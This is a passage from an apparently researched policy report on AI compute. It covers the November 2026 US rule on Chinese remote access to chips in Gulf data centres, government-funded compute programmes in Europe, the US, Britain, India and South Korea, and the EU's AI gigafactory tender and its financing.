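By removing the need for licences, the July rule also removed the licences' limits on Chinese remote access, as Leber and colleagues pointed out. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) put such a limit into the export regulations themselves.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The AI Diffusion Rule used the same measure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the equivalent as about 750 H100 chips. That is at most 300 GB300s, or about four of the 1,400 racks in the first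 phase of Stargate UAE. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies ship more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chinese customers' use counts together, across all "linked data centers" that share their work. If the UAE spreads its campus over several sites and runs them as one system, they will have one limit between them. For a Gulf operator, the rule would work roughly like this:

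| Customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese bank that rents one GB300 rack | No, it is below the threshold |
| Five such banks in the same data centre | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop that uses ten racks only to recommend products | No, but the supplier must report it |
| The Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, renting ten racks | Yes |
| An independent company that rents ten racks to train a model for a Chinese developer | Yes |
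| An Emirati company that runs a Chinese open-weight model for itself | No |

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence, because the Bureau treats the new use as a transfer of the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as a first for the chip controls, which had focused on physical shipments. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. American operators such as Microsoft and Oracle are not exempt.

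Approval under the July rule does not protect G42 from any of this. The new control is in part 744 of the export regulations, which covers restricted uses and users, and approval does not override that part's licence requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule also restates the licence requirement for the UAE and the exception for approved names.

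The rule will affect operators mainly through their suppliers. Before shipping, an exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers and whether any of them are ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A Gulf company that wants more chips therefore has to identify its customers' real owners and keep records as evidence. G42's monitoring system could help, although it cannot reveal every hidden owner. Governments also have a reason to check, because the Bureau may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion.

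The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity was outside its authority, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported a bill to grant it this authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. A cloud company could challenge the rule in court on these grounds, but a Gulf operator probably would not, because it will soon want the Bureau's approval for something else. The Washington Sun reported that in early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

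The November rule loosened one control by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, which the government had never enforced. The November rule also leaves customers without Chinese ties free to rent as much computing as they like in the Gulf.

### Leverage after delivery

The usual argument for selling chips to the Gulf is that dependence gives Washington influence. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued in September 2025 that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale and that it should demand concessions in return. Once the chips have arrived, that influence depends on what the United States can still withhold.

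If the Bureau let G42's approval lapse, the machines in Abu Dhabi would keep running, and a cut-off of spare parts would do little harm for years. If G42 had 100,000 GB300s, could not replace any that broke, and 5% failed each year, about 86,000 would still work after three years. G42 could delay that loss by taking parts from damaged racks. Replacement chips need the same approval as new ones, but other makers can supply many of the pumps, cables and power supplies.

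Missing the next generation of chips would hurt G42 far more. A competitor that replaced its own 100,000 GB300s with Vera Rubin chips would have the computing power of 350,000 GB300s, about four times what G42 had left. The gap would grow with each further generation. G42 could still serve ministries and run older models, but it could not compete for customers who want the cheapest or most advanced computing.

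Software gives faster leverage over some users, because American companies could withdraw their models or suspend accounts within minutes. Open-weight models and software already installed on the chips would keep working, but without updates G42 would find it harder to run new kinds of models and fix security flaws.

The American government also claims some power over the use of installed chips. In May 2026 the Bureau tightened its guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad but let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The wording implies that the Bureau could order them to stop. An American operator in Abu Dhabi would have to obey such an order or face prosecution at home. A Gulf company that ran its own machines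 could refuse, but it would lose its future supplies and might be put on an American blacklist.

Washington can withdraw privileges as quickly as it grants them, because export rules are exempt from the usual public consultation. The July rule took effect on the day the Bureau announced it, and a new administration could reverse it the same way. But a reversal would put American interests at risk. Eight American companies may now build in the UAE under the rule, and the country hosts American troops and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that there is "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies, and doubts that even a hostile Congress would end the cooperation.

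A threat to cut off chips completely is therefore not very credible except in a serious crisis. The Bureau has more leverage when it makes smaller demands. If it told G42 to drop a Chinese customer that rented ten racks, G42 would lose less than 1% of the capacity in the first phase of Stargate UAE by agreeing, but could lose access to Vera Rubin chips by refusing.

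## 2018 to 2026: computers that governments own or reserve for public use

Long before the Gulf campuses, governments funded computing on a smaller scale, mainly for research. A ministry or research agency would buy a supercomputer, place it at a university or national laboratory, and give applicants time on it. The state rarely earned much from this, but it could choose the users, which most investors in a gigawatt campus cannot do.

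### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European Union and its partner countries set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to buy supercomputers together. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Joint Undertaking had deployed 12 supercomputers by July 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

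The most powerful of those in use is JUPITER, which opened in September 2025 in Jülich, western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. EuroHPC owns the whole machine but paid only half the cost, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. EuroHPC allocates computing time jointly with the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German research body, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025).

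Researchers who want more time on EuroHPC's machines wait longer for it. Getting access for small tests takes two weeks from a monthly deadline, and getting it for AI projects in science takes a month. The largest projects go through six months of peer review and have only two deadlines a year, so a team that just misses one can wait about a year for access.

EuroHPC created the AI Factories partly to give companies faster access to computing time. These support centres are attached to the supercomputers and offer data, training and programming help, which is free for start-ups and small firms. By July 2026 there were 19, along with 13 smaller "antennas". A separate group selects industrial projects, which can apply for trial, fast-lane or large-scale access. EuroHPC puts total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. It expects the largest factories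 to have about 25,000 advanced chips each, a quarter of the minimum planned for the EU's later gigafactories.

### Four national programmes

The United States, Britain, India and South Korea also provide public compute, but they differ in how much of it the state owns:

| Programme | Who owns the chips | Who decides on applications | What users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: National AI Research Resource | Research centres and companies that contribute time | The National Science Foundation and its partners | Nothing |
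| US: Genesis Mission | The Energy Department and its partners | The Energy Department | Nothing for selected projects |
| Britain: AI Research Resource | Publicly funded; two universities run them | The research funder UKRI and the science ministry | Nothing |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | IndiaAI, a government body | About ₹65 ($0.70) per GPU-hour, by the official figure |
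| South Korea: state purchases | The state buys them; cloud companies run them | The science ministry | Nothing for universities; 5–10% of the market price for companies |

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly matches researchers with computers owned by other organisations. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and is now making it permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). NSF explains that the operations centre coordinates the providers and runs the website where researchers find them. At Epoch AI's prices, $35 million would buy fewer than 700 GB300 chips, so the programme depends on what its partners contribute. Researchers can apply every month with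 a three-page request, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, has much more money but a broader task. It is meant to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July 2026. Only part of this is for computers. Microsoft added $60 million, including $40 million in credit for its own cloud. By November the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, and partners had promised computing and technology worth $2.5 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

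Some researchers fear that Genesis will take money from other science. Its head, Darío Gil, denied reports of this in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). But IFP, a Washington think tank, says most of the early awards came out of the department's regular budget. The administration asked Congress for another $1.2 billion for 2027 for a new AI and quantum office, which would also build supercomputers. By mid-2026 the House had signalled that it would leave this out, while the Senate was undecided. Without new money, Genesis will have to compete with the department's other research for money.

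Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is closer to the EuroHPC model. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips. The other is Zenith at Cambridge, which has replaced an older machine, Dawn, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The first phase cost £300 million, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and the government has committed £1 billion to expand national capacity twenty-fold within five years.

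In a 2026 call, projects could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, but no cash, according to the UK government. The maximum equals about 160 chips running continuously for a year, or about 3% of the machine. In the route for start-ups and other innovators, assessors sort applications into three tiers, StartupMag reported. The top tier has priority, and a partly random draw can decide which middle-tier projects share the remaining hours. The draw means assessors don't have to invent differences between applications of similar merit.

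India subsidises computing time instead of buying machines. The IndiaAI Mission's budget of ₹104 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) covers this subsidy and other AI spending. Private cloud companies bid to supply GPUs, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that the average price was ₹115 per GPU-hour, or ₹69 after the full subsidy. By 2026 the government was advertising more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau.

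Not every user can get that price. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed an on-demand price of about ₹3,176 an hour for a server with eight Nvidia A100s, an older chip. That is nearly ₹400 per chip, or about ₹240 if the listed price is before the 40% subsidy. The advertised price is probably for longer bookings or cheaper chips.

South Korea has the fastest-growing budget of the four. It spent 1.4 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) on 13,000 GPUs in 2025 and set aside 2.08 trillion won for 2026, DigitalToday reported. For 2027 the science ministry has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for 140 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Money Today (2026). At 72 chips per rack, that is 10,080 chips. Universities and research institutes use the state's share for free, while companies pay 5% to 10% of the market price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of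 Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*.

### Company machines in public laboratories

Some governments let a company pay for part of a supercomputer in return for some of its computing time. The clearest example is Lux, which opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. AMD supplied most of the hardware and some of the money, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, make up a $1 billion project.

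The laboratory's computing centre, the OLCF, runs Lux for the Energy Department and applies the department's security rules. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips, eight to a server, and provides 3.5 million server-hours a year. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, equivalent to about 1,600 chips running continuously. The other half are for paid use. AMD will use some of them for development and testing and offer some to partners.

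The smallest contract for Lux's paid half is 175,000 server-hours (1.4 million GPU-hours) over six months, a fifth of that half's capacity for the period. At most five customers could therefore hold contracts at once, including AMD if it took one. The minimum purchase equals the most that Britain would give one project for free, so the paid half suits companies and large institutes much better than a university group. In exchange for this half, the US government got a working machine about 13 months after announcing it.

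Two Nvidia machines planned with Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago are far larger. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Verdict reported that both would be on Argonne's campus and that Equinox would open in the first half of 2026, but there is no clear public sign that it has. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be. Solstice's chips and network would cost about $5 billion at Epoch AI's prices, as much as the initial federal commitments to the whole Genesis Mission. The companies will therefore probably pay for much of Solstice and want a large share of its computing time in return.

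South Korea also shares capacity with cloud companies. Those that install and run the 9,704 GPUs in its 2026 purchase may use 3,328 of them, about a third, for their own commercial services, DigitalToday reported.

Data centres on public sites do not always provide computing capacity for public use. At the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, on and around a decommissioned federal uranium-enrichment plant, SB Energy will build, own and operate data centres with 8 GW of computing load. According to NVIDIA (2026), OpenAI is the customer for all of it, which leaves nothing for the national laboratories. The promised local benefits include jobs and a community fund, initially $80 million. The initial fund is less than 0.1% of what the buildings and electrical equipment for 8 GW would cost at Epoch AI's prices.

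### How public machines compare with private ones

The usual ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, is a poor guide to AI capacity. It measures very precise calculations of the kind used in physics simulations, and many private AI clusters do not take part. The leader since June 2026, China's LineShine, runs on about 45,000 general-purpose processors of Chinese design instead of GPUs. El Capitan, at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, is second. It has 11.34 million processor cores, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which works out at about 45,000 AMD chips of a type suited to AI. It is the best public machine to set against the largest private sites:

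| Site | Owner or main user | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC | 24,000 | 11 to 20 MW |
| El Capitan, California | US Energy Department | 45,000 | About 30 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | Used by OpenAI | Equivalent to 420,000 GB300s | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | Equivalent to 530,000 GB300s | 1,037 MW |

The private power figures are estimates for November 2026 from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The chip equivalents assume 140 kW per 72-chip rack. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* gives JUPITER's power as 11 MW, while slides hosted by ECMWF, the European weather centre, give an upper limit of 20 MW.

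New Carlisle has about 35 times El Capitan's power. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and at the low end of that range the ratio would be about 25. NVIDIA says OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene on a cluster of more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. That cluster has about ten times JUPITER's computing power and would use up Britain's largest allocation of GPU-hours in 14 hours.

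The gap is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In the TOP500 list, the top ten machines did not change between June and November 2026, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

### What public compute is useful for

No public machine in use could train a model like GPT-6 Astra in a reasonable time, but most academic research does not require that. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to see its intermediate calculations. Commercial services generally hide these, but researchers can see them by running an open-weight model on chips they control. One Lux server has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, just enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

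The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University offers this kind of access to researchers across the United States. It uses NAIRR resources and a university-run cluster in Illinois, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NAIRR also supports research into vulnerabilities in AI tools. Public machines are particularly useful for safety testing, because a researcher who depends on a developer for computing time has a reason not to embarrass it. Public machines do not give researchers access to closed models unless the developer agrees to share the weights or the law requires it.

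Independence from cloud companies is a good argument for JUPITER and Isambard-AI, where public institutions run the machines and choose the users. The argument is weaker for NAIRR, whose company partners could stop contributing, and for India, where the state owns almost none of the chips. Even JUPITER depends on Nvidia. JUPITER's second module is to use more than 2,600 processors designed in Europe, but they were so late that heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* described them as already out of date. They would add about half a percent to JUPITER's speed on physics calculations.

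IFP doubts that the Energy Department should try to lead in AI computing. It argues that because industry spends so much more, the department may do better to coordinate projects and reduce their risks. This argument is convincing for training the largest models, but less so for research that companies have no commercial reason to support, where a few hundred chips can be enough.

### Delays, idle chips and the price of Nvidia

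Europe provides some evidence for the frequent criticism that governments buy too slowly, though not all public projects are slow. As of March 2025, the AI Factory in Poland was due to open in 2026, according to heise online's *JUPITER*, but EuroHPC's board approved the tender for its PIAST supercomputer only in November 2026. That month the board also approved the cancellation of a tender for an industrial supercomputer (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Bristol finished the design of Isambard-AI in early 2024 and admitted regular users to the full machine in August 2025, according to University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, which is about as fast as Epoch AI expects for a private building in Abu Dhabi.

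Ageing chips are a harder problem. When JUPITER opened, its chips were a generation older than the Blackwell chips that private companies were already installing in large numbers. A commercial operator can buy new chips with the rent it collects, but a laboratory that gives computing time away has to ask for another grant. Older chips still suit many research projects, so their age matters most to start-ups competing with companies that use newer hardware.

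There is more evidence of demand than of use. In South Korea's first large allocation, 514 applicants asked for 13,712 GPUs and the ministry granted 159 of them a total of 4,224, DigitalToday reported. These requests don't prove that all the chips are in use, because people ask for more of anything that is free or nearly free. The ministry checks monthly how much its national AI projects use their GPUs, takes back underused chips, and lends idle ones to other applicants, according to DigitalToday.

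In India, the number of GPUs advertised is a poor guide to how many are working. Of the 34,333 approved by June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. By February 2026, the IndiaAI Mission had received only ₹4 billion of its ₹104 billion, according to a calculation on veda.ng (2026), a personal website. The same source reports no proof in parliamentary records that use of the pool was close to the advertised scale.

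The official register, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, lists ₹13.3 billion in allocated subsidies, which suggests more activity. At 40% of the average price, that would pay for about 290 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 GPUs for ten months. But an allocation is only permission to use chips, and the total covers the programme's whole life. Start-up executives and researchers told Business Standard (2026) that cheap computing alone is unlikely to close India's gap in AI.

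Much of the public money goes to Nvidia, which also supplies most of the private clusters. Money Today reported that South Korea's 2027 budget allows 27.5 billion won (about $19 million) for each Rubin rack, more than twice what foreign media had estimated. That is 382 million won per chip, about 3.5 times the 2025 average. By Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack is also 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell rack, so South Korea would get roughly the same computing power per won as two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the 2025 purchase included some older chips and the budgets may cover different extras.

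Governments could bargain harder by buying together, as EuroHPC's members do, or by using suppliers other than Nvidia. The Energy Department chose AMD for Lux and El Capitan, and Cambridge used Intel chips in Dawn. Researchers using these machines have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which takes skilled staff that a small university group may not have.

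## February 2025 to December 2026: the European Union's AI gigafactories

EuroHPC owns JUPITER and helps to decide who uses it. For the AI gigafactories, which will be much larger, the European Union has chosen to have private companies finance, build and run the sites, with the EU and its member states as customers. By early December 2026, almost two years after the EU announced them, EuroHPC had not selected any sites.

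### From a summit speech to a law

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactory plan at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It was part of a promise to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, of which €150 billion was a pledge from the European AI Champions Initiative, according to *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026) by Open Future, a European digital policy think tank. In EU announcements, money to be "mobilised" includes private investment that officials hope to attract. The gigafactories' share of the €200 billion was €20 billion, for four or five sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

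EuroHPC then asked companies to express interest by June 2025. The European Commission counts 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. Together they were worth €230 billion, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA*, but they were not binding. A year later, Clubic expected only about ten firm bids.

The EU also needed a new law, because EuroHPC's existing powers did not cover gigafactories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle every stage of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation allows two kinds of public support: a contribution to the cost of the computers or a guaranteed purchase of computing time.

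EuroHPC JU at first leaned towards grants. Its 2025 presentation proposed that the EU and member states pay up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment. Its later guidance would have let each bidder choose between a grant and a purchase. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites, offers only the purchase. The maximum public share is 34%, close to the earlier 35%, but the money now arrives after the site has opened.

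### How the guaranteed purchase works

A winning consortium signs a contract of up to six and a half years with EuroHPC, which acts for the EU and the member states. The consortium raises all the money for construction and has at most 18 months to open the first phase. The public buyers start paying only after the site passes a technical audit, and they pay in instalments over five years at prices agreed in advance, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). In return, they receive a guaranteed share of the computing time.

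The EU may contribute at most 17% of the consortium's spending on computing equipment, and member states must at least match the EU's contribution. Computing equipment includes processors, storage, networking, racks, cooling for this hardware, and the software needed to offer AI services. The consortium also pays for the building, utilities and running costs, but these are not counted when calculating the cap.

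The tender has one lot for medium sites and one for large sites, and each site is to be built in two phases. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten countries that want to host a gigafactory and eight more that will only contribute.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
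| Minimum chips in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Possible hosts | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

Gigafactories can meet their chip minimums with fewer chips if they use newer models, because EuroHPC counts in equivalents of the H100, a chip from 2022. AION, a French consortium that includes the telecoms companies Iliad and Orange, plans 288,000 H100 equivalents in 200 MW, Clubic reported. That is consistent with a site full of GB300s, each counted as 2.8 H100s. At this ratio, a large gigafactory could meet its final minimum with about 36,000 GB300s, roughly a third as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE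 will hold. Together, all seven gigafactories at their minimum size would have about half the computing power that OpenAI's Abilene site had in November 2026.

Consortia may build more, and EuroHPC gives bigger sites a higher score, but the EU's contribution stops at the ceiling for the lot.

### What the public share comes to

EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Suppose that one costs €4.5 billion and that €3 billion of this is for computing equipment, about the same proportion as in Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt site:

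| | Amount | Share of equipment | Share of whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU purchases at the 17% cap | €510 million | 17% | 11.3% |
| Matching purchases by member states | €510 million | 17% | 11.3% |
| Public total | €1.02 billion | 34% | 22.7% |
| Of which phase 1, for a large site | €400 million | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Of which phase 1, for a medium site | €200 million | 6.7% | 4.4% |

For a medium site the public total would be slightly lower, €1 billion, because the EU's ceiling there is €500 million.

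With a grant of €1.02 billion, the consortium would have had to raise only €3.48 billion. Under the purchase model it must raise the full €4.5 billion, although it can show lenders a contract that pays €204 million a year in return for computing time. At an interest rate of 8%, five of these payments would be worth only about €730 million at signing, even if both phases opened together 18 months later.

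According to Epoch AI's figures, a data centre costs about 22% of its purchase price each year, so this site would have to earn around €1 billion a year to cover its costs. The public buyers would provide a fifth of that, and other customers would have to provide the rest. If only the phase 1 money arrived and the consortium built the whole site anyway, the public share would be 8% for a large site and 4% for a medium one.

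A guaranteed purchase is safer for taxpayers than a grant or direct ownership, because they pay nothing if the site never opens and are not left with ageing chips. EuroHPC will also adjust prices in later contracts to reflect the performance of newer chips, so public users should benefit as computing gets cheaper.

This safety comes with a weaker claim on the machines. The first contract for a medium site divides the public computing time equally between platforms for developing models and ready-made AI services. For a large site, the split is 60% to 40%. A public body that wants to train a very large model can ask for its time in one undivided block, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it, and the two sides must agree on the arrangement.

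### Committed and hoped-for money

The Commission describes the programme as €10 billion of public money that should attract at least €20 billion of private investment. Most of the public money is not yet available:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Available |
| Member states, phase 1 | At least €1 billion | Must match the EU; some states were still completing their budgets in November 2026 |
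| EU budget for 2028 to 2034 | €4 billion | Depends on a budget the EU has not adopted |
| Member states, phase 2 | At least €4 billion | Indicative |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | Expected |

The Insider's *Еврокомиссия открыла конкурс на строительство семи ИИ-«гигафабрик» на €10 млрд*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, likewise puts the money available now at €2 billion. The EU's contracts will commit it to only the first phase. Once money for the second phase becomes available, a consortium has 12 months to expand to full size, so it needs land and a grid connection for an extension that may never receive public support.

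The support matters least to the most ambitious bidders. AION's bid is for a project costing more than €10 billion. France, which is in the group for medium sites, has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity. Together with the EU's €100 million, that would cover at most 2% of AION's cost. If both phases were fully funded and France matched the EU's contribution without adding more, the public share would be at most 10%.

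The Commission's totals are also hard to reconcile with the 17% cap. For the public side to spend all €10 billion, the seven consortia would have to buy at least €29.4 billion of computing equipment. If equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost, as in the example, the sites would cost €44 billion. At the same ratio, the cap would limit public purchases to €6.8 billion on a total investment of €30 billion. Either private investors must put in far more than €20 billion, or the public side will spend much less than €10 billion.

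### Missed dates and missing bidders

EuroHPC's 2025 presentation scheduled the tender for the last quarter of that year. In December 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, postponed it to January or February 2026, according to Orru's *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. It opened at the end of July 2026, with bids due on 12 November.

On 22 October, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. Two weeks later the deadline for medium sites moved again, to 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho reported that in late November EuroHPC gave bidders for large sites until 30 December to prepare their proposals.

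The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because they often submit large bids in the last days before a deadline. EuroHPC chose the February date to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. According to the preamble of the 2026 regulation, member states should have submitted those commitments before the tender opened.

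Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory bid of the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, called the latest delay unprofessional and asked for predictable rules in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. In Germany, three insiders told the newspaper Handelsblatt that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a consortium planned by the construction group Hochtief, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* in December. All three companies declined to comment, and it is not clear whether Hochtief will find other partners.

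The Spanish consortium still intends to bid for a large site. Its members are the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. But Telefónica was considering keeping only 10% to 15% of the venture, according to Clubic.

The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. That looks optimistic for the medium sites, because EuroHPC will receive those bids only in February and independent financial experts must then assess each business plan. If the consortia sign in mid-2027 and use the full 18 months, the first phases will open at the end of 2028.

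### Who would rent the other four-fifths

Three participants in the process told the news site Reporter that companies' early interest was giving way to doubts about the business model, according to a summary by Fakti. Industry experts told the site that the main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The second was uncertain public funding. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, has said the company will take part only if industry and governments guarantee demand beforehand.

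Mistral, an obvious potential customer, is building its own data centres in Sweden and near Paris, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. It has also reserved capacity at the French campus led by MGX. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the programme's national focus "completely stupid" and wanted something European and far more ambitious. The tender does allow projects across several countries if one site reaches at least 75,000 chips.

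Two other complaints in Fakti's summary are weaker. Industry experts objected to an equal split between training models and running them, because they put current demand at 30% for training and 70% for use. But the tender's split is between development platforms and ready-made services, and customers can run models on either. It also applies only to the computing time that public bodies buy, and the consortium can sell the rest of its capacity however it likes. The summary's claim that public money covers only the chips is wrong, because the 17% also applies to other computing equipment.

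Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered doubts about demand by saying that the plan was "not just about raw compute power, it's about sovereign compute". He argued that European industry needs places where European law fully protects its data and no foreign government can interfere. Such a market probably exists. France's order is for public administrations, including research and hospitals, and České Radiokomunikace has agreements with Multiverse and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts.

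But a hospital or ministry mostly runs finished models, which takes far fewer chips than training a large one. Regnier's argument therefore supports secure computing in general better than it supports sites of 75,000 chips or more. In a related criticism, the think tank interface argues that the Commission treats a lack of computing power as the main reason Europe lags in AI and neglects the question of who will use the new capacity. Among other solutions, it proposes securing one or a few anchor customers with very high demand, which in Europe are often American.

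### The exception for global cloud companies

The tender defines sovereignty as Europe's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control over the gigafactory. To this end it contains several rules:

- European owners must control the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium.
- The host company must have its legal seat in the EU, and the facility must be there too.
- Qualified staff of the coordinator or host must run the core systems from within the EU.
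- A public governance body must approve major changes of ownership, and any customer from outside the EU that raises security concerns.

These rules protect the public side more than Bpifrance's 25% stake appears to at the French campus, where MGX has a majority. Companies from the United States, the UAE and Qatar may still join a consortium, but Saudi Arabia is not on the list of eligible countries. MGX could therefore invest in a gigafactory but not coordinate it. Bidders must also declare large financial contributions from foreign states.

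The biggest exception is for global cloud companies, which may become anchor customers and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent. The services they sell on it need not meet the sovereignty conditions, though checks on the identity of final users still apply to the whole site. An American cloud company would remain subject to the CLOUD Act, so American authorities could demand data it holds in a European gigafactory. Regnier's promise of data beyond the reach of foreign governments would not hold for that part of the site.

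In March, the industry group EAIF asked the Commission to reserve capacity for European users and require prior approval for everyone else (EAIF, 2026). EAIF thought it was inconsistent to let the large cloud companies use publicly funded capacity that was meant to reduce their dominance. The July tender requires approval only in cases that raise concerns.

Open Future argues that the companies with enough demand to make the sites viable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The example supports this, because a consortium with 80% of a €4.5 billion site to sell would find it hard to refuse an American cloud company that offered to rent half the site. Public buyers would have 20%, leaving only 30% for European companies. Bidders must explain how they will attract more European customers over time, but they propose the timetable themselves.

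The exception is reasonable to defend because an American tenant could pay for much of a site that would otherwise not exist, and European customers could take over its capacity when the contract ends. Until then, the number of chips in the gigafactories will be a poor measure of how much computing power Europe controls.

Open Future also argues that building such large sites before the demand exists steers European AI towards uses that need them. This argument is less convincing, because a site with 75,000 chips can serve thousands of small customers as well as one large training run. But the minimum size rules out a network of small sites, which might suit hospitals and ministries just as well.

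### American chips

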